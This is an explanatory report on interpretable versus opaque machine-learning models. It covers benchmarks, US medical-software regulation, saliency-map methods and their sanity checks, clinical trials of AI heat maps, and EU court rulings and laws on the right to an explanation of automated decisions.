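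A much larger comparison, *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), is less favourable. It tested 16 types of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053 and scored the models with Elo ratings, as in chess. A model rated *d* points higher than another should beat it on a share of datasets equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Model | Elo rating | Expected share of datasets on which it beats the EBM |
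|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 83% |
| LightGBM, a form of boosted trees | 1532 | 80% |
| EBM | 1292 | – |
| Random forest with default settings | 1000 | 16% |

The EBM is clearly better than a basic opaque model but usually loses to the best ones. The ratings don't measure the margins, because a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models, which are large neural networks already trained on many other tables, did best on small datasets. A hospital would give such a model its past cases along with the new patient's data, and the model would make a prediction without further training. There would be no rules or weights specific to the hospital's task to print out. One such model, TabPFNv2, accepts up to 10,000 training cases, just enough for the 9,847 patients that Caruana and colleagues used to train their pneumonia model.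 Newer models such as TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2 have joined the benchmark, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026).

These results weaken the claim that interpretable models are as accurate as opaque ones. But this kind of benchmark would not have revealed the asthma problem. It tests a model on cases drawn at random from the same set of records as its training data, and in those records asthmatics died less often. A model that treats asthma as protective would therefore score higher than one that doctors have corrected.

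Rudin proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. After TabArena, many sellers could avoid such a ban by citing a small advantage in accuracy. Her weaker proposal now seems more useful. It would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives, so that a hospital or court could decide whether the difference justified using the opaque model.

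### Obstacles to using readable models

Interpretable models can be hard to build. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally difficult, and experts have to decide what counts as readable in their field. Many organisations have no analysts with the right training. Rudin replies that a flawed model does more harm when the stakes are high, and that the extra work can be worthwhile. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed accuracy by at most 1 percent. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these made a larger difference.

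The owner of a model may also have good commercial reasons to keep it secret, since nobody will pay for each use of a published three-rule list. Rudin believes that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they then make public. Some worry that people will game a published model, but she answers that a well-designed score should improve only when the person really becomes a better risk. This argument works for a borrower who pays off debts, but less well for fraud detection.

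Some models are interpretable in form but too long to follow. The additive model for hospital readmission has more than 4,000 terms, which no doctor will read. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much they affect one patient, since usually fewer than 100 matter. Rudin describes a loan model with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. The bank needs to show an applicant only one rule that applies to her, such as "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts". That reason is completely faithful to the model and, unlike a SHAP value, doesn't depend on a comparison group. But she might fix the problem and still be refused under another rule, and a bank examiner would have to read all the rules.

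Readable models are harder still to use for text. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism of explanations but argues that her remedy is out of date in many fields, because nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. He proposes dividing the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, a diagram of how facts affect one another's probabilities. In a claim for benefits, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the documents, and a published network would reason from them. The claimant could then challenge a particular step. Leonelli admits that translating language into the network's fixed categories is an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads a payslip, the network's calculations may be correct but based on the wrong income.

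For images, a short list of rules about individual pixels would be meaningless. Rudin describes a neural network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in that set. These comparisons determine the answer, so they are not a post-hoc explanation, and such networks have been about as accurate as the opaque ones they were based on. But the network's measure of resemblance is also learned, so a birdwatcher can see that it matched two throats without knowing which features made them count as similar.

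## Image explanations and diagnostic advice in hospitals

Software that reads medical scans usually relies on an opaque neural network, but the doctor who uses it remains responsible for the patient. If the software reports pneumonia and she suspects heart failure, she has to decide whether to overrule it. An explanation would help her most if it let her recognise when the software is wrong.

Makers of image software usually offer doctors a saliency map, or heat map, a coloured layer over the scan. Other medical software gives advice based on a patient's records, and American law gives its makers an incentive to show doctors the basis for that advice.

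### Advice that doctors can check for themselves

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including many kinds of software. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
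3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA published its interpretation of these conditions in 2022 and revised it twice in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency made the first revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The current version is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January.

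To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the maker tell doctors which patients the software is for and what information it needs. The maker should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. When the software gives advice, it should point out anything that might affect that advice for the patient concerned, such as a missing test result.

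An opaque model could satisfy all of this, because most of it concerns how the maker built and tested the software. The FDA adds that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to each patient. But its recommendations don't include a test of whether such an account is faithful. They also aren't binding, so a maker may use another approach that lets doctors review the basis for the advice.

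The exemption doesn't cover urgent decisions, because the doctor would have no time for a review. The FDA is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which it says gets worse under time pressure. It doesn't intend to regulate a tool that predicts future heart trouble from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted heart trouble in the next 24 hours. The National Law Review points out that many health care decisions could count as time-critical.

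Under the first condition, software that analyses an X-ray is always a device, however well it explains its results, but a program that summarises a radiologist's written findings may be exempt. Congress in effect let a doctor's review replace the regulator's for some software, but not for the image software that produces saliency maps.

### A label for the hospital

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies software for electronic health records. Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. These include the developer, the source of funding, the intended uses and the training data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosure to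 a nutrition label.

This requirement ends on 28 December 2026, the date GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives for most of ONC's new rule to take effect. The rule also removes developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the change. Clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients, the cost discouraged investment, and ONC thought other rules already covered the safety of algorithms. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some said the labels were really for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

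The commenters have the better argument. A doctor gains little from reading who funded a sepsis alert, but a purchasing committee needs to know whether anyone has tested the alert on children before installing it in a children's ward. Hospitals can still demand this information in their contracts. A maker that wants the FDA exemption also has to give doctors some basis for reviewing the software's advice, though it no longer has to fill in a standard list.

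### How a saliency map is computed

A neural network treats an X-ray as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, and calculates a score for each diagnosis. The simplest saliency map shows how much the score would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. This rate of change is called the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

- x is the list of pixel brightnesses.
- S is the score for one diagnosis, such as pneumonia.
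- E(x) is the map, which has one gradient for each pixel.

Suppose an image has only four pixels, with brightnesses of 0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. A tiny network looks for two patterns, P and Q, and combines them:

P = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃)

Q = max(0, x₃ + x₄ − x₂)

S = 2P + 5Q

For this image, P is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. Q is 0 because 0.8 − 0.9 is negative, so the score is 2.0. Brightening the second pixel by 0.01 raises P by 0.02 and the score by 0.04, so its gradient is 4. The gradients for the four pixels are 2, 4, −2 and 0. Many maps use absolute values, so the second pixel would appear brightest and the fourth would stay dark.

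A gradient is reliable only for tiny changes. Brightening the third pixel by 0.2 would raise the score from 2.0 to 2.1, although its gradient of −2 suggests a fall to 1.6. The score would rise because the change switches on Q, which had no effect on the original map.

A real scan has many thousands of pixels, and maps of their raw gradients tend to look speckled. Researchers have developed several alternatives:

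- *Gradient × input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- *Guided backpropagation* works backwards through the network and discards negative values along the way, which produces a cleaner picture.
- *Grad-CAM* uses the network's last layer of image filters, each of which produces a coarse grid showing where it found some pattern. The method weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids together and sets negative results to zero.
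- *Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail.

### Scrambling the model

A saliency map that explains a model should change if the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

They first replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, with random ones. They started with the layers nearest the output and worked back towards the image, drawing new maps as they went. For a large network that recognises everyday objects, this took 17 stages, after which nothing it had learned remained.

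In the second test, they shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven". They trained one network on the shuffled labels and another on the correct ones, then compared the two networks' maps. The first network could memorise its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones.

| Method | What happened to the maps |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially |
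| Grad-CAM | Changed |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Positive and negative values were scrambled, but the outline of the object remained visible |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Barely changed when the weights were random |

The four-pixel image shows how an outline can survive. Suppose that random weights change the gradients from 2, 4, −2 and 0 to 6, −2, 4 and 2:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
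|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Gradient, random network | 6 | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient × input, trained network | 0 | 3.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Gradient × input, random network | 0 | −1.8 | 3.2 | 0 |

The two sets of gradients are completely different, but multiplying each by pixel brightness gives maps that are zero at the dark pixels and highlight the two bright ones. If the maps are drawn without minus signs, a viewer sees the same object in both. On a chest X-ray, a map like this could trace the ribs and lungs even if the network had learned nothing about disease.

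Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any model. Such a map can't help a developer find a fault in a model or show a doctor why the model produced a diagnosis. It may still convince the doctor, because she would expect a good model to rely on the edges of a tumour.

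Later researchers questioned parts of the tests. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) accepts that a good map should depend on the model's weights, but points out that a method can fail the tests for other reasons, such as the choice of task or the removal of minus signs before the comparison. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

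These replies defend integrated gradients better than they defend guided backpropagation. They also matter less to a doctor than to a researcher, because a doctor sees only the picture. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that a statistical measure sometimes distinguished two maps that looked much the same. A method can also pass the tests without being faithful, because its map could change whenever the model does and still highlight the wrong pixels.

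### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Researchers can also test a saliency map by comparing it with the areas a radiologist marks. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues did this for seven methods and ten kinds of finding. Grad-CAM generally performed best, but all seven methods were significantly worse than a separate group of radiologists at locating the findings. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

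*MedicalPatchNet* uses the same collection of X-rays to compare an ordinary neural network with one that scores small patches of the image separately and averages the results. The patch network's map shows exactly how much each patch contributed, so it is faithful by design. The two networks were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.907 for the patch network and 0.908 for the ordinary one. The most important point on the map fell inside the expert-marked area 48.5 percent of the time for the patch network, compared with 37.6 percent for the ordinary network with Grad-CAM.

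Even a faithful map pointed outside the marked area about half the time. When a map disagrees with a radiologist, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the model is using something she wouldn't use. For example, a model might recognise a collapsed lung by the tube a doctor has already inserted to treat it. Agreement with radiologists measures whether a map is plausible, so a faithful map of a bad model should score poorly on it.

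Some medical researchers still treat plausible heat maps as proof that a model works. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* describes a few Grad-CAM pictures as "compelling evidence" that a model had learned real signs of cancer. But the average overlap with areas marked by pathologists, measured as the shared area divided by the total area covered by both regions, was only 0.08. At that score, two regions of equal size would share about 15 percent of their area.

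*PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians gave 100 heat maps from chest X-rays an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. A doctor needs a map that looks different when the model is wrong. The review couldn't show whether these maps do, because all 100 came from cases that the model had classified correctly.

### Whether heat maps protect doctors from bad advice

The best-known trial of this question is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant saw the symptoms, test results and chest X-rays of up to nine patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) each were to be the cause.

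Two cases came without AI advice, to measure how well participants did alone. Six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see only the predictions.

Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from deliberately biased models. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and a third for COPD when the X-ray was blurred. Their heat maps tended to highlight areas with little relevance to the disease, which gave participants a chance to notice the bias.

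Without AI, participants were right 73.0 percent of the time.

| Advice | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Heat maps appeared to reduce that harm by 2.3 points, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps could have slightly increased the harm or removed more than half of it. Participants who had them still did far worse with the biased model than with no AI.

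Two-thirds of the participants didn't know that AI models could be biased in this way, so training might help. Real models rarely have faults this crude, and doctors who use a model every day may learn when to distrust it. But a real fault might be harder to see on a heat map than a deliberate one.

In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues studied 220 doctors who read chest X-rays with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was explained either by marking the suspicious area on the image or by comparing the image with a typical example of the disease. When the advice was right, doctors were more accurate with the marked area (92.8 percent) than with the comparison (85.3 percent). When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6 percent with the marked area and 26.1 percent with the comparison, so marking the area gave doctors no better protection against bad advice.

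Recent studies of specialists have been more encouraging. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without heat maps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and they took about a quarter less time. But the reading with heat maps always came second, and no group read the images twice without them, so practice and familiarity could account for some of the gain.

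In a 2025 study in *Nature Communications*, Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas, and compared an ordinary AI system with one that gave detailed explanations in terms that dermatologists use. Accuracy was 2.8 percentage points higher with the explanations. This is a modest gain on a small set of images, but it suggests that explanations may help specialists more if they describe what the model found as well as where.

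### Testing instead of explaining

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that hospitals should not rely on current explanation methods to justify individual decisions. A heat map may show that a model used the lower left lung, but not whether it responded to fluid there, the shape of the heart or a flaw in the image. The doctor has to guess, and she is likely to assume that the model used whatever feature she would have looked for. The explanations are also not guaranteed to be accurate, so she would need a way to know when to trust the explanation as well as the diagnosis.

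They would instead have hospitals rely on thorough validation, which means testing a model on patients whose data was not used to develop it, including patients at other hospitals. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults across many cases, but they object to using them as reassurance about a single patient.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that good evidence of a treatment's effects matters more than an account of its mechanism, because medical theories are often incomplete or wrong. Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. London would apply the same standard to AI and limit each system to the tasks for which researchers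 have validated it.

Irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors predicted sudden death, so doctors once prescribed certain drugs to suppress them. The reasoning was sensible and easy to explain, but a trial published in 1989 found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

The comparison between drugs and software is limited because a pill contains the same chemical in every hospital, while a model may become less accurate when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats a different population. Hospitals therefore have good reason to keep checking a model after installing it, but the checks don't necessarily require explanations. For example, Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare programme in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, but the figure rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed them. That comparison revealed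 a serious problem without anyone having to explain how the AI worked.

A stronger argument for explanations is that they can reveal faults that ordinary validation misses. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied models that had seemed almost perfect at detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays but performed far worse on images from other hospitals. Saliency maps helped show why and suggested what developers should fix. They highlighted features such as text markers at the edge of the image, which differed between the sources of the training data.

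The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective is a harder case for validation, because it could have passed a test at any other hospital that sent asthmatics to intensive care. Only a trial in which the model influenced treatment could have shown the danger directly, and patients might have died as a result. Validation is therefore most convincing when it measures what happens to patients as well as whether predictions match old records.

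Another objection is that a doctor, like a defendant facing AI evidence, can't tell from an error rate whether the system is wrong in a particular case. Ghassemi and colleagues could answer that she can't tell from a heat map either, and the JAMA study supports them. A better aid might be a reliable estimate of the model's confidence, or a second opinion from someone who hasn't seen its answer.

Validation also can't settle disagreements about goals. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall pointed out in 2019 that ranking cancer treatments by how long patients live reflects a choice that some patients would reject, because they care more about avoiding side effects. These patients need to know what the system ranks treatments by, but not how the network calculates the ranking. A trial could show that the system's advice prolongs life without showing whether these patients should want it.

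### What a mammography trial can establish

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women shows how much researchers can establish from outcomes without explaining the model's reasoning. Gommers and colleagues published the results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and most of the lower-risk mammograms were read by only one radiologist. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

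| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | No more than without AI | – |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 12% fewer, not statistically significant | – |

AI-supported screening would have caught about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers. Interim results had also shown that it cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, according to ecancer's report on the trial. This kind of evidence concerns what happened to women after the radiologists had used the software, which a heat map cannot show.

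The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings is especially important because screening can raise the detection rate without helping anyone, by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. If screening catches dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear before the next appointment. The 12 percent reduction is consistent with this but could be due to chance. It is stronger evidence that AI-supported screening was no worse than the standard method than that it prevented more harm.

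Radiologists in the trial could see the marked areas and judge for themselves whether each contained a tumour, and the marks may have contributed to the result. Because the trial compared two complete screening procedures, the researchers could not say how much of the benefit came from the marks, the risk scores or the way the software divided the work. The trial therefore doesn't show that explanations are useless in mammography.

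The result is also specific to the software and screening programme tested. A hospital elsewhere might have different scanners, less experienced radiologists or a newer version of the software. It would need to check that the women it screens resemble those in the trial before relying on the Swedish figures, and then keep counting the cancers that its screening misses.

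## The European right to an explanation and the Austrian credit score case

A trial can show that a system works well on average, but a person it has turned down may want to know what happened in her own case. In the European Union, she can often ask under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Lawyers argued for years about how full an answer she was entitled to. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the bloc's highest court, resolved much of this dispute in a case about an Austrian phone contract.

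### A contract for ten euros a month

A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK wanted to know how the agency had reached that result. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

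Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information, according to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her more. It had already sent her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the information the agency had sent CK didn't let her understand how it had produced her score. The agency still sent her nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged the city's decision in court.

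The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included the data the agency had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each fact, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. To let CK check the answers, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

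The court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK received suggested that her credit was very good, while the assessment used by the phone operator suggested that she couldn't be trusted to pay ten euros a month. In February 2022 the court asked the CJEU what the GDPR required.

### Whether the right existed

The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" only in recital 71. Recitals are introductory text that helps judges interpret a law but is not binding. The binding articles refer to "meaningful information", and Article 22(3) adds rights to have a person intervene, to express a view and to contest the decision.

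In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR gave people a right to general information about how a system works, but not to an explanation of a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is only meaningful if it helps people use their other rights, and that this can require an explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) described the question as still unsettled and called it a "persistent myth" that EU law requires every AI decision to be explainable.

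It was also unclear who would have to explain a credit score. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". A credit agency could say that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision, while the lender might not know how the agency calculated it.

The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by holding that a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when agreeing to, refusing or ending a contract. The court had paused CK's case to wait for this ruling. But the ruling did not settle how much the agency has to tell people about the logic behind the score, as Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out.

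### What the company has to tell her

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the system works and the result it reached for them. The court relied heavily on the purpose of the right, reasoning that people can't properly contest a decision they don't understand the reasons for. According to the law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), the ruling ended the debate over whether the right existed.

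The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Using a complicated model does not excuse the company from this duty, and the CFPB told American lenders the same in 2022.

The court said that a company cannot explain a decision just by handing over its algorithm, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the company might instead tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different, which is a form of counterfactual explanation.

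Suppose an agency rates a customer from 0 to 100 on three facts and takes the average. The pass mark is 65:

| Fact | Her rating |
|---|---|
| Age | 90 |
| Time at current address | 80 |
| Neighbourhood | 10 |
| Average | 60 |

The agency could truthfully tell her that it gave the three facts equal weight, but she still wouldn't know why she failed. She would learn more from the formula, (90 + 80 + 10) ÷ 3 = 60, but not how her address became a 10. She would understand more if the agency told her that she would have passed in a neighbourhood rated 25 or higher, since (90 + 80 + 25) ÷ 3 = 65.

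*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer law blog, treats this kind of statement as a requirement. The judgment says only that the Vienna court "could" find such a statement sufficient, so other explanations may also comply. Such a statement may be more useful for making a new application than for challenging the decision.

The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation. If the agency had shown CK one profile and given the phone operator another, she was entitled to see the one the operator used and to have the difference explained. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself, but the CJEU did not grant her that right. She has a separate right to check that the agency holds the correct data about her, but not an automatic right to test its formula or see other people's scores.

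### Who decides what stays secret

Austrian law normally denied people access to their data when this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception because someone has to weigh the interests in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much of it the person may see. The same procedure applies to data about other people, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. The company can't use either objection to refuse all information.

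A European judge can at least obtain the formula and compare it with the company's explanation, which is a clear improvement on the *Loomis* case. But this will protect people only if the court or authority has someone who can test the model.

*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how an agency weights their data. CMS points out that the ruling leaves open how much information a company must give the authority and what safeguards will protect that information. The firm thinks this uncertainty may discourage companies from claiming secrecy at all. If it does, some applicants would get fuller explanations without a dispute.

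### How national courts and authorities have handled requests

Earlier national decisions often required less disclosure. Górski reports in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) that courts in several countries concluded that people did not have to be given enough information to recalculate their scores. An Amsterdam appeal court required disclosure only of the overall weights, meaning how much each factor counts across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Berlin's data protection authority went further and was the first to require companies to justify automated decisions.

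Overall weights alone seem unlikely to satisfy the 2025 ruling. In the example above, each fact has an overall weight of one third, but the customer lost her contract because of the neighbourhood rating. The right recognised by the CJEU covers the result in her case, so she needs a local explanation as well as a global one.

The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar question. The CJEU left the Vienna court to decide what the agency had to send CK. On the day of the ruling, the privacy organisation noyb complained to the Swedish authority about a bank that had refused to explain a mortgage rate, citing trade secrecy. That complaint could test how the right to an explanation applies to the price of a loan, not just a refusal to lend.

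### Two newer rights

Since CK's dispute began, the EU has added explanation rights to its AI Act and its new Consumer Credit Directive. They differ in when they apply and who has to explain:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects, based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
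| Content | How the system used her data to reach the result | The system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision |
| Who must explain | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which may be a credit agency | The organisation that used the system and made the decision | The lender |
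| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 August 2026, on a literal reading | 20 November 2026 |

The newer rights matter most when a person takes part in the decision. If a loan officer reads a score, studies the file and then refuses the loan, the decision may not be "solely" automated, so the GDPR right may not apply. The directive still covers the refusal because the assessment involved automated processing. Likewise, Article 86 could cover a manager's decision about whom to interview from a list ranked by AI.

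Neither newer right would clearly have helped CK. The directive covers consumer credit, which probably doesn't include an ordinary phone contract. The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, partly because scores affect access to services such as telecommunications. But the agency ran the scoring system and the phone operator refused the contract, so each might argue that the other owed her the explanation under Article 86.

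Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't apply to credit scoring, because the directive already provides that right. This seems correct for loans. After the 2025 ruling, companies may similarly argue that EU law already provides the right for fully automated decisions. If that argument succeeds, Article 86 would apply mainly to decisions that people make with AI's help.

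There is some disagreement about whether Article 86 is already in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring or hiring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026.

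*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the right's practical reach follows the postponed timetable. A reasonable argument for this is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them have been postponed.

The literal reading still seems stronger. In the amendment, legislators justified the delay by citing the late arrival of technical standards, guidance and national authorities. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to tell an applicant what part an AI ranking played in rejecting her. But the employer may have trouble explaining the ranking itself, because the developer's duty to supply instructions for interpreting the system's output has been postponed. CMS reported in March 2025 that a national court had already asked the CJEU to interpret Article 86.

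The United Kingdom has had its own rule, Article 22C of the UK GDPR, since February 2026. Organisations that make significant decisions solely by automated means must give people information about those decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Because the UK has left the EU, its courts may consider the CJEU's 2025 ruling but don't have to follow it.

### What lawyers made of real explanations

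The CJEU told companies what an explanation must achieve but did not say which technical method to use. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge the output of several methods. They invented a bank that refused loans using a random forest, an opaque model. Nine GDPR experts completed a questionnaire in the role of the bank's legal adviser, and the researchers then interviewed six experts.

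Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three explanations of a single refusal. The three explanations were a SHAP chart for that customer, altered applications that the model would have accepted (generated by DiCE), and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for an approval (generated by LORE).

Most of the experts found the explanations unhelpful for understanding the decision and unsuitable for judging whether it was lawful. They liked the chart of the whole model least. One said it was impossible to "build up a coherent argument" for a customer's creditworthiness from that chart alone.

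The altered applications did somewhat better. A small majority thought customers could use them to contest a refusal, but the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the refusal was lawful and fair. One expert thought they were "great to make a customer happy", because they showed how to improve the next application, but found it hard to imagine how a customer could use them to detect discrimination.

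The experts also saw one correct refusal and one in which the model had wrongly predicted that the customer was a high risk. Their opinions of the explanations did not differ noticeably between the two.

Nine experts are too few to rank the methods, and each saw only some of them. They also judged charts and tables with short descriptions, while a bank could present the same information in a clear letter. But if GDPR specialists struggled with the explanations, ordinary customers would probably find them even harder.

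### Matching methods to legal duties

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, reached a more favourable view of SHAP. They worked out what properties the AI Act requires of an explanation and rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on each. For Article 86, they wanted an explanation of one decision that was faithful, robust and brief:

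overall score = (faithfulness + robustness + brevity) ÷ 3

- Faithfulness is the average of two ratings, for including only facts that affected the result and for leaving none of them out.
- Robustness combines a rating for stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations, with a rating for resistance to manipulation. The latter counts half as much because they thought that Article 86 only partly required it.
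- Brevity is a rating for using few facts.

They divided the ratings by five, so a perfect score is 1. DiCE, for example, gets 1 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation. Its robustness is (1 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 1.5 = 2 out of 5, or 0.40. The formula gives these results for three of the methods:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
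| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

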